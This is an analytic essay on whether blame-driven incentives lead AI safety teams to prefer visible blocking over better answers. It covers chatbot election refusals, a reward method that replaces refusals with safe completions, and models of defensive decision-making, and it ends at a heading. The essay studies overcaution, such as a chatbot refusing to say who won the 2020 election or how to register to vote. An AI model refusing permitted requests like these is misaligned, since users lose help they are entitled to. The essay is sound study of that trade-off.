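# Do Organizational Pressures Push AI Safety Teams Toward Visible Blocking Over Less Visible Harm Reduction?

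## What is the claim, and what would show it to be true or false?

AI companies employ safety teams to keep their products from causing harm, whether by helping someone who intends it or by misleading an ordinary user. Much of this work involves choosing where to put effort. For example, a team worried about what a chatbot will tell people about an election can block the topic, so that every question about voting gets the same polite non-answer. Or it can spend the same effort making the answers safer, by connecting the chatbot to official records and testing it on the questions voters ask. One worry is that these teams' organizations reward the block, which managers, regulators and journalists can easily see, and hardly reward better answers, even when better answers would leave people safer.

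Companies have made this choice both ways. In March 2024 Google stopped its chatbot, Gemini, from answering election questions in countries that were voting that year, "out of an abundance of caution". Even a user who asked how to register to vote was referred to Google Search, The Guardian reported in *Google's AI Chatbot Gemini Restricts Election-Related Queries* (2024). Google later extended the restrictions to other AI products, including the AI summaries in its search results. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, kept answering. According to *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), Anthropic tests its models on 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones, and shows voters a banner that points to a nonpartisan information service. It also checks whether questions about the 2026 US midterms trigger a web search, and in the two models it tested they did so 92% and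 95% of the time. By September 2026 Google had moved the same way, announcing in *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (Richardson, 2026) that the Gemini app would connect users with official polling locations and registration deadlines. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes a similar link between ChatGPT and official voting data.

### What safety teams do, and who judges them

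Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes one such team in some detail. Its members write the usage policy, which sets out what customers may do with the models, and advise the colleagues who train them. They test each new model before release. After release, they run safety classifiers, separate AI systems that check conversations in real time for particular violations. When a classifier flags a request, the system can add instructions that steer the model's reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply. Other staff look for patterns that no single conversation would reveal, such as an automated influence campaign. Anthropic also has a range of rapid responses ready for jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards.

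The same team therefore does both kinds of work. In 2024 it worked with outside experts to examine when Claude might give voters outdated information, and responded with the banner. For conversations about self-harm, it took advice from a crisis-support organization on how Claude should respond, "rather than having Claude refuse to engage completely".

Managers inside the company judge this work, and so do a growing number of people outside it. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how testers from a US and a UK government institute attacked the company's classifiers before and after release and reported the weaknesses they found. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* adds METR, an independent evaluation group, and outside experts who probe the company's policies. The company also pays members of the public who report universal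 jailbreaks. These outsiders mostly look for harm that gets through. In Anthropic's account, the company itself does most of the checking for the opposite mistake, turning away people who meant no harm, as with the 300 legitimate election requests.

### Legibility

Legibility is how easily someone outside a piece of work, such as a manager, regulator, journalist or court, can see, count and judge it. The idea comes from the political scientist James C. Scott, in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), whose leading example is the scientific forestry of late eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony. Officials there wanted a single number for each forest, the revenue from its timber, and foresters learned to estimate it by sorting the trees on a sample plot into size classes and scaling up. They then began to plant forests that were easier to count, with trees of one species and age in straight rows and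 the underbrush cleared away. Neatness became the sign of good management, and a forest guard whose section looked untidy could expect trouble. The first crop of spruce, which could take eighty years to mature, was a great commercial success, but it had drawn on soil built up by the old mixed forest, and later generations of trees produced 20 to 30 percent less. Scott uses the story as a metaphor for large commercial firms as well as for states. His later essay *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010) makes a related point, that local people choose place names that suit their neighbors, while officials need ones a stranger can use.

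A manager unfamiliar with the system can find a topic block in the written policy, give the date it took effect and count how often it is triggered. When a chatbot gives the right deadline to a voter who was about to miss it, the manager has nothing to count. Scott's story is only a partial parallel, because the officials wanted timber revenue and fear of blame plays no part in it. The tidy forests also reversed a wood shortage for most of a century, so a measure can be both easy to count and good.

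### Two kinds of measure, two kinds of error

Blocking means any measure that stops a request, output, post or user outright, including refusals, filters, bans and removals. Harm reduction, a term from public health, means making an activity less harmful without forbidding it. A team makes a false positive when it treats a harmless request, post or person as harmful, and a false negative when it lets a harmful one through.

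OpenAI has tested a form of harm reduction directly against refusal. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, start from a dilemma that refusal training creates for policy staff: they can tell a model never to answer questions about virology, or they can accept that it will sometimes give out dangerous detail. The researchers' way out is to judge the answer instead of the question. During training, each answer receives a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the model's reward is their product:

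*r = h × s*

A clearly dangerous answer has *s* = 0 and gets no reward, however useful it is. A bare refusal has *s* = 1 but gets almost no reward because its *h* is close to 0. The model does best by helping as far as the policy allows and, when it has to decline, giving a reason and suggesting something safer.

The researchers then compared two models that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers rated about 90% of the new model's answers safe, against 87% for the model trained to refuse. They preferred the new model's answer for helpfulness in 53% of comparisons and the refusing model's in 30%. However, the new model did slightly worse on safety when requests were openly malicious, though the researchers think the additional failures were mild. The company was testing its own method, but the literature review in *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing line of work that also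 replaces bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives.

A request can be harmful or harmless, and a team can block it or allow it. The four outcomes differ a good deal in who notices them.

| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Prevented harm. The team can count the block, but nobody sees the harm that did not happen. | False negative. The victim may notice, and journalists, regulators and courts may follow. |
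| Harmless request | False positive, a lost benefit. The user notices and usually just goes elsewhere. | Ordinary help. The user benefits, and nobody credits the safety team. |

A team that replaces a block with safer answers moves requests from the left column to the right. It can no longer report those requests as blocked, and it risks the outcome most likely to make news.

The 2026 midterms showed how quickly that news can come. In May, *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported that nearly 36% of election answers from four leading chatbots contained a factual error. In September, *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) described in Time a study in which nearly a third of voting answers were incomplete or outdated. In October, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election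 Information* (Gardner, 2026) announced a nonprofit's analysis of 151,872 AI answers. A week later, NPR made the analysis a national story with *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarizes NPR's figures, which show that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

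Anthropic had always allowed Claude to answer voting questions, and Claude gave wrong or outdated information on them one time in three. Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. Its models had scored 100% and 99.8% on its own tests, but those tests measured whether the models helped with legitimate requests and declined harmful ones, so a model can pass them and still get Michigan's registration deadline wrong.

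Withheld answers are easier to miss. States United's *AI and Elections* reports that around February 2, 2026, Google's AI began answering some questions with only a list of links instead of a summary, apparently more often for questions about elections. The researchers noticed the change because they happened to be running a study at the time.

### Four claims in one

The worry about safety teams combines four claims, which need separate evidence:

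1. Outsiders notice harms that a team lets through far more than they notice prevented harms or lost benefits.
2. Staff respond to that difference when they decide what to block.
3. As a result they block more than their own honest estimate of the risks would justify.
4. The extra blocking costs more than it saves.

The claim about visibility would fail if lost benefits drew as much attention as harms of similar size. Lost benefits sometimes do draw attention. In late October 2026 Google's AI Mode, the chatbot built into its search engine, named the winners of the 2016 and 2024 presidential elections but told users to look up 2020 for themselves. Screenshots spread on social media, and within two days Newsweek had covered the story (Bickerton 2026, *Google responds to its AI refusing to say who won 2020 election*). Google's 2024 block on election questions also has an entry in the AI Incident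 Database, a public catalog of harms involving AI. But both cases were unusually likely to be noticed. Anyone could reproduce the refusal in seconds, everyone knew the right answer or could see that the question was innocent, and the subject was politically explosive. A refused question about drug interactions has few of these features. Evidence that ordinary refusals reach managers as reliably as ordinary failures do, such as through complaints or cancelled subscriptions, would count against the claim.

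The best evidence on whether staff respond to visibility would come from cases where exposure changes and danger stays the same. For example, a new liability rule or a burst of press coverage might make a known risk more embarrassing without making it any larger. If the team's decisions did not change, that would count against the claim. So would evidence that staff mostly responded to something else, such as a launch date. The claim depends on decisions being meaningfully influenced by what the sociologist Michael Power calls secondary risk, the danger of blame or loss to the organization itself. Google's change of course on elections suggests that this influence has limits. The company brought election information into Gemini four months after Bloomberg reported the error rates of chatbots that included Gemini.

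The claim that teams block too much should be judged against what a reviewer with a perfect view of all four outcomes would block, not against zero false positives. Where one missed request could lead to many deaths, even that reviewer would turn away a lot of harmless people, because the right threshold depends on how the harm from a miss compares with the harm from a needless block. The same reasoning applies at lower stakes. At the rates NPR reported, a million answers about voting logistics would include 59,000 that could mislead a voter and 861,000 with no error. A team that blocked all million would lose the 861,000 error-free answers but might still be right, if missing a deadline is far worse for a voter than an extra click to an official website. To refute the claim of excess, one would have to show that teams block no more than such a reviewer would.

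A team could block more than its own estimates support and still do good if the danger turned out to be larger than anyone thought, so the balance of harms and benefits needs its own test. The most direct test is to lift a block, or replace it with safer answers, and measure the added harm and the added help. If the harm outweighed the help, the claim would be false for that case. Yuan and colleagues ran roughly this experiment, though they graded answers and did not measure harm to anyone. The election studies supply half of the evidence needed, since they count errors but not the voters whom a chatbot directed to the right polling place.

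A block that does more harm than it prevents can have causes other than bad incentives. One is a technical failure. Google blamed AI Mode's failure to say who won the 2020 election on a "technical gap" in the system that checks election answers against news coverage and historical records. Molloy (2026), in *Why Wouldn't Google's AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?*, guesses that the checking failed and the system then sent users elsewhere by default, but points out that nobody outside the company can tell a glitch from a decision. Another possible cause is that the technology has changed since the block was introduced. Yuan and colleagues consider outright refusal appropriate for the models of 2023 but too crude for later ones.

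A company's motives for a block are hard to determine, even when it announces the block in advance. Google restricted Gemini's answers about elections in March 2024, shortly after a scandal over the chatbot's historically inaccurate images of people. It had announced the restrictions the previous December, before the scandal, so the scandal does not explain the original decision. The Guardian observed at the time of the block that AI companies seemed increasingly willing to block questions that might bring a public relations backlash. A general fear of embarrassment could still explain Google's decision, but so could a sound judgment that the model was not yet reliable enough to tell people how to vote.

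## Why might a sensible reviewer block too much?

A confident, careful and honest reviewer can still block too much if wrongly approving something is worse for them than wrongly blocking it. A short formula shows how this happens and when the same reviewer would block too little.

### The right threshold and the private one

Suppose a reviewer must allow or block a request and puts the chance that it is harmful at *p*. Allowing a harmful request costs society *H*. Blocking a harmless one costs society *B*, the value of the help that someone did not get. Allowing therefore has an expected cost of *pH*, and blocking has an expected cost of *(1 − p)B*. Blocking is the cheaper choice when *pH > (1 − p)B*, which rearranges to

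*p > B / (B + H)*

If a missed harm is 99 times as bad as a needless block, then *B* = 1, *H* = 99 and the threshold is 1%, so even a perfectly fair reviewer will block requests that are 98% likely to be innocent.

Now suppose the reviewer personally bears only a share *a* of *H*, perhaps through blame after an incident, and a share *b* of *B*, perhaps through complaints from customers. The same comparison gives a private threshold:

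*p > bB / (bB + aH)*

| Share of *H* borne (*a*) | Share of *B* borne (*b*) | Reviewer blocks above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | about 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | about 9% |

In the second row, the reviewer's organization hears from victims and journalists but rarely from refused users, so the reviewer blocks too much. In the third row, the manager listens to refused customers, and the reviewer blocks too little. No real reviewer bears half the loss from a disaster, but only the ratio of *b* to *a* affects the threshold. Someone who bears a thousandth of each loss still blocks at 1%, but may not try hard to estimate *p*.

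The two distortions in the table are each a factor of ten, in opposite directions, but they lead to different losses. Suppose 1,000 requests each have a 0.5% chance of being harmful. The over-cautious reviewer blocks them all, which loses 995 units of help and prevents 495 units of harm, for a net loss of 500. If the chance is 5% instead, the permissive reviewer allows them all, which preserves 950 units of help and lets through 4,950 units of harm, for a net loss of 4,000. Leniency therefore does more damage per request when *H* is large. Over-caution can still do more damage in total if far more requests fall in the low-risk band, as seems likely for a general-purpose chatbot.

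A large enough *H* justifies a great deal of blocking even without any distortion. If missing a harmful request is a million times as bad as a needless block, a reviewer should block any request with more than about a one in a million chance of being harmful. Given 10,000 requests that each have a one in 10,000 chance, a fair reviewer blocks them all. On average, that stops one harmful request and turns away 9,999 innocent people, yet it prevents about a hundred times as much harm as the needless blocks cause. A high ratio of false positives to real catches is therefore weak evidence of bad incentives, especially since harmful requests are so rare that most of the requests flagged by even an accurate classifier will be harmless.

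The formula also explains why motives are hard to infer from behavior. A team that blocks at 0.1% may be protecting itself, with *b* equal to a tenth of *a*, or it may bear both costs equally and believe that a missed harm is 990 times as bad as a needless block. Its decisions would be the same either way, so telling the two apart requires other evidence, such as managers' admissions that they choose defensively.

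Safety teams usually have a third option, a safer answer. Suppose it removes 90% of the harm and keeps 80% of the help. With *H* = 99 and *B* = 1, a fair reviewer would give ordinary help when the chance of harm is below about 0.2%, block above about 7.5%, and choose the safer answer in between. The over-cautious reviewer from the table, who makes the same comparison using private costs, starts blocking at 0.8%. Between 0.8% and 7.5%, this reviewer refuses requests that a safer answer would have handled better. These figures are invented, but whenever *b* is smaller than *a*, the reviewer switches from the safer answer to blocking at too low a risk.

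### Rewarding what a manager can count

Safety teams also divide their time between working on filters, which produce a count of blocks, and improving answers, where progress is harder to count. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) developed the standard economic theory of jobs in which some tasks are easier to measure than others. Its opening example is the proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics expected teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking, because the tests capture only basic skills.

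In the model, an employer pays a wage of *αx + β*, where *x* is measured performance, *β* is a fixed salary and *α* is the bonus rate. The worker divides effort between two tasks, and how burdensome the work is depends only on the total effort. The worker therefore spends each hour on whichever task earns more. If the employer can measure only one of the tasks, the worker will put all their effort into that task for any positive bonus rate.

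Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a result about such a job, using the example of a home contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not courtesy or attention to detail, and a job done with no care is worth nothing. The best contract of this form then pays a flat wage with no bonus for punctuality, even if the contractor does not mind financial risk. On a flat wage, the contractor is content to do a certain amount of work and has no preference about how to divide it, so the homeowner can ask for a sensible mix. With a bonus for punctuality, the contractor would no longer be willing to go along with that request.

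By this reasoning, a safety team whose managers reward blocks would stop improving answers. A promotion or praise at a quarterly review could have the same effect as money. The problem may be worse for shared work, and making a chatbot's answers safer usually takes policy writers, engineers and outside experts working together. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that when nobody can tell who contributed what to a joint effort, bonuses for individual projects draw people away from it.

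The extreme result depends on the worker not caring which task gets done. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for people who enjoy some work, but not for people who think one task matters more. Someone who took a safety job to prevent harm may ignore a small bonus for the less useful task. The two tasks may also help each other. In a more general version of the model, if teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach higher-order thinking, the case for rewarding test scores gets stronger. Likewise, staff who study blocked requests learn what innocent users were trying to ask, which should help them write better answers.

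What a company counts also matters. Anthropic's election tests score help with legitimate requests as well as refusal of harmful ones, so at least some of the supposedly invisible work is measured. Companies also count users, revenue and launch dates. If those measures decide who gets promoted, the same theory predicts that companies will neglect safety work in general, including filters.

### Watching the decision or watching the result

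Managers also form opinions of how good reviewers are, even when no bonus is involved. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) shows that a manager who sees more does not always judge better when experts care about looking competent. In the model, an expert gets a private hint about the true situation and picks one of two actions. Neither the expert nor the employer knows whether the expert is competent, and the expert wants only to raise the employer's estimate of that competence.

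Prat's worked example is abstract, but it fits a security reviewer who has to say whether a strange pattern of requests is an attack. Half of the patterns are attacks, and half of the reviewers are able. Able reviewers recognize every real attack, but on harmless patterns they do no better than a coin toss. The other reviewers are tossing a coin every time. If everyone reports honestly, and the manager sees both the report and the truth, the manager's estimate that a given reviewer is able will be:

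| Report | It was an attack | It was harmless |
|---|---|---|
| "Attack" | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| "Harmless" | 0 | 1/2 |

Only a poor reviewer ever misses a real attack, so calling a pattern harmless can ruin a reviewer's reputation but never improve it. A reviewer who believes a pattern is harmless therefore does better to call it an attack. Every reviewer ends up reporting an attack, whatever they believe. These reports are right half of the time, and the manager learns nothing from them about anyone's ability.

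The outcome improves if the manager sees only whether each report was right. A correct report then raises the manager's estimate that the reviewer is good to 3/5 and a wrong one lowers it to 2/5, so reviewers do best by following their own judgment. Their reports are right five times in eight, and the manager gradually learns which reviewers are good.

This theory explains why reviewers might conform, but not why they would conform by blocking. They could equally settle on "harmless" if the manager would think badly of anyone who disagreed, as might happen in a company that expects competent people to ship products. The breakdown of honest reporting also depends on able reviewers being much better at spotting attacks than at recognizing harmless patterns. If they raised false alarms on no more than a quarter of the harmless patterns, reviewers could still report honestly even with every decision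 visible.

Prat then considers managers who see consequences only some of the time. Only the fear of being proved wrong keeps experts from conforming, so a manager who watches their decisions can do more harm when results come to light less often. Safety teams seem to be in a similar position, since their managers can read every block in a log but rarely find out what a blocked user would have done. Their case is harder than Prat's, because in the model the chance that the truth emerges does not depend on what the expert chose. A safety reviewer who blocks a request usually prevents anyone from learning whether it was dangerous, whereas if a reviewer wrongly allows one, the harm may be reported in the news.

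Better information about results can make decisions worse when one kind of mistake does much more harm than the other, as Fox and Van Weelden show in *Costly transparency*. An expert who expects to be judged on results may choose whichever action is most likely to prove correct. A request with a 5% chance of being harmful is probably harmless, so a reviewer who wants a record of correct decisions will allow it, even though blocking it is the right decision when *H* = 99.

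The expert in Prat's model also works alone, under a contract that does not tie pay to results, and does not know their own ability. Prat reports that experts who know something about their ability conform less, although the main results still hold. An experienced reviewer with a secure reputation might be more willing than a new recruit to call a pattern harmless.

### Officials who answer to complaints

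Complaints are an easy way to find mistakes, because the people who make them often know the facts. But Prendergast (2003) argues in *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* that officials can also give in to clients for fear of complaints. The theory applies to clients who want a benefit whether or not they should have it, just as guilty and innocent suspects both want to go free. These clients complain when an official wrongly refuses them the benefit but keep quiet when they wrongly receive it.

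Suppose an official's judgment is right with probability *q*, and in this case the official thinks the client should be refused. If the official refuses, there is a chance of *1 − q* that this is a mistake, and then the client complains and the manager investigates with probability *c*. If the official gives in, that is a mistake with probability *q*, but nobody complains, and the manager finds out only through a spot check, which happens with probability *s*. An official who wants to avoid being caught in an error will refuse only if

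*(1 − q)c ≤ qs*

Suppose an official is right 90% of the time, and a manager investigates every complaint and spot-checks a tenth of approvals. When the official thinks a client should not get a benefit, refusing carries a 10% chance of being caught in a mistake, and approving carries a 9% chance. The official therefore approves the benefit, despite being 90% sure that the client should not get it. Prendergast shows that the manager's best response, which can look like incompetence, is to ignore some valid complaints and spend more time on cases that nobody complained about.

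After a scandal, the Los Angeles police department made complaints easier to file and began investigating all of them, up from between 50% and 70%, according to Chicago Booth's *Inefficiency Is a Matter of Perspective*. Complaints rose from 1,912 in 1997 to 5,280 in 1999. Officers responded with what they called "drive and wave", staying in their cars instead of confronting suspects. In *Drive and Wave*, Prendergast (2021) found that arrests fell by 40% relative to crimes after oversight increased in 1998, then returned to their old level once it eased in late 2002. The county sheriff's department, which had no such reform, showed no such change, even at stations surrounded by areas that the city police patrolled. The fall, the recovery and the comparison with the sheriff's department make this strong evidence that complaints change behavior. It is less clear whether the public lost out,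 since Chicago Booth also reports that shootings involving officers fell by 45% in 1998.

At an AI company, the closest match to the refused client is a customer whose request a filter has blocked. Prendergast's argument implies that reviewers will allow too much if managers listen mainly to such customers. But when an AI system's answer does harm, the victim is often a third person, who has every reason to complain, and journalists may take up the case. If managers listen mainly to those people, the same argument implies that reviewers will refuse too much. The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago draws a similar lesson from Los Angeles in its summary of the study. The reforms there had focused on the police and suspects, and the institute recommends giving victims a part in oversight as well.

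Some of the model's assumptions suit police work better than chatbots. Prendergast assumes that an investigation always uncovers the truth, so nobody gains by complaining about a correct refusal. An AI company that investigates a blocked request for details of a virus may be unable to tell a vaccine researcher from someone pretending to be one, and both can complain. But most chatbot users want help that the company would be glad to give. *Consumers and Agency Problems* (Prendergast, 2002) finds that feedback improves decisions when clients and the organization want the same thing. So complaints about refused homework questions are probably worth acting on, even if complaints about refused virology questions are hard to interpret.

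### Conviction and committees

These theories mostly describe one person responding to pay, reputation or punishment. People on safety teams may also care about the outcome, which the threshold formula can include. Suppose the over-cautious reviewer in the first table, with *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.05, also cares about society's losses and adds 0.5 to the weight on each kind. The total weights become 1 on *H* and 0.55 on *B*, and the threshold rises from 0.1% to about 0.55%, which closes roughly half of the gap between the reviewer's threshold and society's. Caring about the outcome might instead widen the gap for someone who joined a safety team out of fear of catastrophe and minds a missed attack far more than a stranger's wasted afternoon. Public criticism can also weaken people's motivation. Prendergast told Chicago Booth that people in jobs such as policing and social work are motivated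 by doing good, and that constant blame could make them less so.

Teams also make many of these decisions together, and then the voting rule can matter as much as anyone's incentives. Suppose the three reviewers in the first table sit on one committee and agree about *p*. If any member can block a request, the committee's threshold is 0.1%, that of its most cautious member. If everyone must agree to block, the threshold is 9%. A majority vote gives 1%, which happens to be right. A company could have over-cautious safety staff and still block too little if a product manager makes the final decision.

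### How people judge a decision afterwards

Two habits of judgment affect how much blame a reviewer can expect. One is outcome bias, the tendency to rate the same decision as worse when it turns out badly. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) first demonstrated it with 20 students, and *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated part of the experiment with 692 people. Participants read about a man with a heart condition who could have an operation that would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy but that kills 8% of patients. They then rated the decision to operate on a scale from −3 to 3. The average rating was 1.78 among those who read that the operation had succeeded and 0.68 among those who read that it had failed. Even among the few dozen who said outcomes should not count, the ratings differed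 by 0.75.

A reviewer who correctly allows a request with a 0.5% chance of harm can expect blame if the harm occurs. A blocked request has no visible outcome to affect anyone's judgment, so outcome bias mostly raises *a* and encourages blocking. Some of this blame may be reasonable. As Baron and Hershey note, a bad result is fair evidence of a bad decision when the judge does not know what the decision maker knew. A manager who never saw the reviewer's estimate of *p* has some grounds to suspect that it was careless.

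The other habit is omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from acting more harshly than the same harm from failing to act. In a 2020 experiment with 313 people, Jamison and colleagues found that participants rated harm as more immoral, and assigned more responsibility for it, when someone had caused it by acting. FORRT's *Omission and commission in judgment and choice* records the experiment as a successful replication of an older study. When a system answers every request unless a reviewer steps in, blocking is the action, so omission bias favors allowing and works against the fear of blame for a missed harm.

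Before a product launch, the default is reversed, because nothing reaches the public until someone approves it. Tetlock and Boettger (1994), in *Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims*, asked people to judge whether a drug was acceptable for the US market. Participants who felt accountable for the decision were especially unwilling to accept risks from a drug that was not yet on sale. If the risk was moderate or high, they were also more likely to delay the decision or pass it to someone else, even though the drug would save many more people than it killed. The same person might therefore be too slow both to approve a new model and to restrict one already in use.

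However, it is not always obvious who has acted. A reviewer may feel that letting a request through is doing nothing, but a grieving family reading the transcript will see that a company's product wrote the harmful words, and may regard a refusal as the omission.

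## How do organizations come to manage blame instead of danger?

Auditors check a company's accounts so that investors and lenders can rely on them. The main danger is that the accounts are badly wrong and nobody notices. Power (2004), in *The Risk Management of Everything*, a lecture to British chartered accountants, calls this the primary risk. He argues that over the previous two decades auditing firms had also begun to consider a secondary risk to themselves, the money and reputation they would lose if an audit went wrong. Firms became choosier about their clients and more preoccupied with quality control.

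Any single firm has good reason to protect itself from blame. The actions of a few employees brought down the accounting firm Andersen, and its competitors took note. Power thinks the trouble starts when every firm does this. Society gives auditors a monopoly over certain work, and in return expects them to make judgments that are reasonable at the time but may turn out to be wrong. A firm that worries mostly about blame will give heavily qualified opinions that are hard to fault but not very useful. Power's most familiar example is the reference a university writes for a student. Each university lowers its own risk by keeping references bland. Employers then learn little from them and pay consultants to investigate applicants instead. A university that went back to writing frank references would take on the risk alone, so none has much reason to go first.

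Staff change their habits too. To show that it manages risk, an organization sorts risks into finer and finer categories, makes someone responsible for each, and keeps records that an outsider can check. Employees start to worry about proving they followed the procedure, which leaves them less time for the danger itself. Power does not equate this with caution, since a firm with excellent paperwork can still take large risks.

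Power also concedes that the two risks can coincide. If a company's main asset is its reputation, protecting that reputation is good management. AI companies may fit this description fairly well, since a chatbot that helped someone commit a murder would be a disaster for both the victim and the company. But Power adds that the distinction still matters for individuals, because a manager can lose a career over an incident that the company survives.

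A company that manages blame also manages danger only if the public reacts to the things that do harm. In 1995 Shell planned to sink Brent Spar, a disused oil storage buoy, in the Atlantic. Power cites calculations that this was the option least harmful to the environment. Campaigners organized a boycott of Shell's filling stations, which reduced sales, particularly in Germany. To protect its reputation, Shell gave up the plan in favor of what it believed was a worse option. Safety teams face a similar mismatch if one widely shared bad answer damages the company more than a million useless ones.

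Power supports this argument with examples but does not measure how much effort goes into managing secondary risk or what it costs. His evidence that accountants' concerns had shifted comes from what he calls an "impressionistic" review of twenty years of two trade magazines.

### Three ways to avoid blame

In *The Blame Game*, the political scientist Christopher Hood sorts officials' ways of avoiding blame into three types. Presentational strategies change how people see an event, for example by spinning the story or keeping quiet until attention moves on. Agency strategies arrange formal responsibility so that blame will fall on someone else, such as a contractor. Policy strategies change what the organization does so that it can be blamed for less. International Affairs Review's *Not My Fault* (2011) attributes this behavior to officials' career incentives, since a reprimand permanently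 damages their reputations while success earns only modest notice.

Google's 2024 block on election questions would count as a policy strategy if its purpose was to avoid blame, because a chatbot that gives no answers about voting cannot give a wrong one. Sending users to an official voting website is partly an agency strategy, since the election authority is responsible for any mistake on that site. But the official site is also more likely to be right than a chatbot, so a company that cared only about voters might do the same.

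Hood's scheme also shows why fear of blame need not lead to blocking. A press statement or a clause in the terms of service may deflect criticism at less expense than a filter, without changing the product, so a company under commercial pressure might well prefer them. According to an LSE review of the book, Hood expects politicians and senior managers to claim credit where they can, as well as avoid blame. Hood also sees some good in blame, which can help establish who was responsible for a failure.

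### Safety work and the safety of work

Factories and building sites have employed safety staff for much longer than AI companies. In *Safety work versus the safety of work*, Rae and Provan (2019) distinguish two things that people often confuse. The safety of work is the prevention of injury. Safety work is whatever an organization does mainly to manage safety, such as risk assessments, training sessions and accident statistics. They argue that because the safety of work is extremely hard to measure, evidence of safety work takes its place.

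The two researchers made this more concrete for Australian workplace inspectors in a 2020 talk, *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?* Rae said that workers are protected by having suitable tools, a reasonably safe site, a safe way of doing the job and other people nearby. Inspectors rarely see these. Even the employer of some roadside repair crews has to phone the supervisor for directions, so those crews always know when a visitor is coming. Inspectors therefore check documents, and companies produce documents for them to check. Provan had come across a 26-page method statement for spraying weeds with a non-toxic product from a hardware store. Field workers at another company told him that they reported only the problems they could not hide.

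This is another form of legibility, but it only partly corresponds to blocking. A filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a nerve agent acts directly on the danger, much as a guard on a circular saw does, whereas the monthly chart of filtered requests is safety work. Rae and Provan's theory predicts that AI companies will produce plenty of charts and policies whether or not these make anyone safer. It predicts a preference for filters over better answers only to the extent that the results of filtering look better on a chart.

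Rae and Provan see a reason to keep safety work even when it prevents no injuries. Without it, they argue, an organization could not convince outsiders that it was doing enough, and those outsiders might stop it from operating. An AI company with nothing to show a regulator might be in the same position.

Studies of safety staff also raise doubts about their power to block anything. *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) found that safety professionals concentrated on administrative, social and demonstrative tasks and often could not say what a task was meant to achieve. When their advice conflicted with line managers' objectives, the objectives came first.

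### How often managers choose defensively

In a defensive decision, a manager believes that one option is best for the organization but chooses another for self-protection. Decisions alone seldom reveal this motive, so Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A* (short for "cover your ass"), asked managers to report it themselves. They surveyed a large German public administration with about 20,000 managers on six levels. Section heads received an email invitation and passed it down through the levels of managers below them. The researchers estimate that between 1,500 and 2,700 people received it, and 950 took part.

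Managers in the survey reported how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year had "a defensive component". The average was 2.5. Four in five reported at least one, and 17% said at least half of their decisions were defensive.

Managers also described how their teams dealt with failure, for example whether the first response to an error was to look for the person responsible. Those whose teams handled failure more constructively reported fewer defensive decisions, with a correlation of −0.31. This fits the idea that blame causes defensiveness, but the survey can't show that it does, because both measures came from the same questionnaire and an unhappy manager might answer every question negatively. Together, all the factors in the researchers' fullest model, including age, experience and job satisfaction, explained about 13% of the variation between managers.

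Artinger and colleagues think the true number of defensive decisions is higher, since people underreport their own faults and some bosses may have withheld the invitation because they feared the results. But the wording of the question may have inflated the count. Managers were first told that such decisions were frequent, and a decision can have "a defensive component" and still be mostly in the organization's interest. The researchers also had ties to a private company, Simply Rational, and they recommend training as a remedy.

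The most common motive in the managers' examples of defensive decisions, found in 35% of them, was avoiding conflict, usually with colleagues or subordinates. One manager kept a senior team member who seemed certain to damage the team's services, because moving that person would have meant a confrontation. In another 19% of examples, the manager gave in to pressure from above, as when one hired an internal candidate over a better-qualified outsider. Neither of these two decisions was the safe choice for the organization, and few of the managers were worried about lawsuits, unlike doctors who practice defensively. The researchers point out that defensive decisions can even lead to recklessness, as when investors before the 2008 financial crisis bought assets they thought overpriced because everyone else was buying. A safety reviewer who dislikes conflict and faces an impatient product team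 may well approve a launch for defensive reasons.

A later study, *Coping with uncertainty* by Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (2025), used an experiment, which can provide better evidence about causes. The researchers gave workplace scenarios to 315 managers in a large organization to study psychological safety, the feeling that one can take risks at work without blame, and authentic leadership, meaning leaders who are honest, fair and consistent. *Fending for Yourself in the Workplace*, a summary by University of California, Riverside students Tran, Nandula and colleagues (2025), reports that about 18% made defensive choices when both were missing, compared with 12% when psychological safety was low but the leader was authentic. Where people felt safe, authentic leadership made no difference. Neither factor had a significant effect when the researchers considered it alone.

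The researchers also estimated that defensive decisions cost the organization 10.8% of its annual revenue in missed opportunities. They call this a first estimate, and it rests on managers' guesses. Tran and colleagues report that participants considered 20% of their own most important decisions defensive, compared with 34% of their coworkers'. Participants valued a defensive choice at about 70% of the best one, a loss of 30%. Multiplying that loss by the share of defensive decisions gives a cost of 6% using the managers' reports about themselves and about 10% using their reports about coworkers. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether managers judged themselves or their coworkers more accurately. Nobody measured lost revenue, and a manager who misjudged which option was best would also misjudge the cost of rejecting it. The figure is weak evidence about the size of the loss at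 that organization and provides very little evidence about AI companies.

### Why prevention earns little credit

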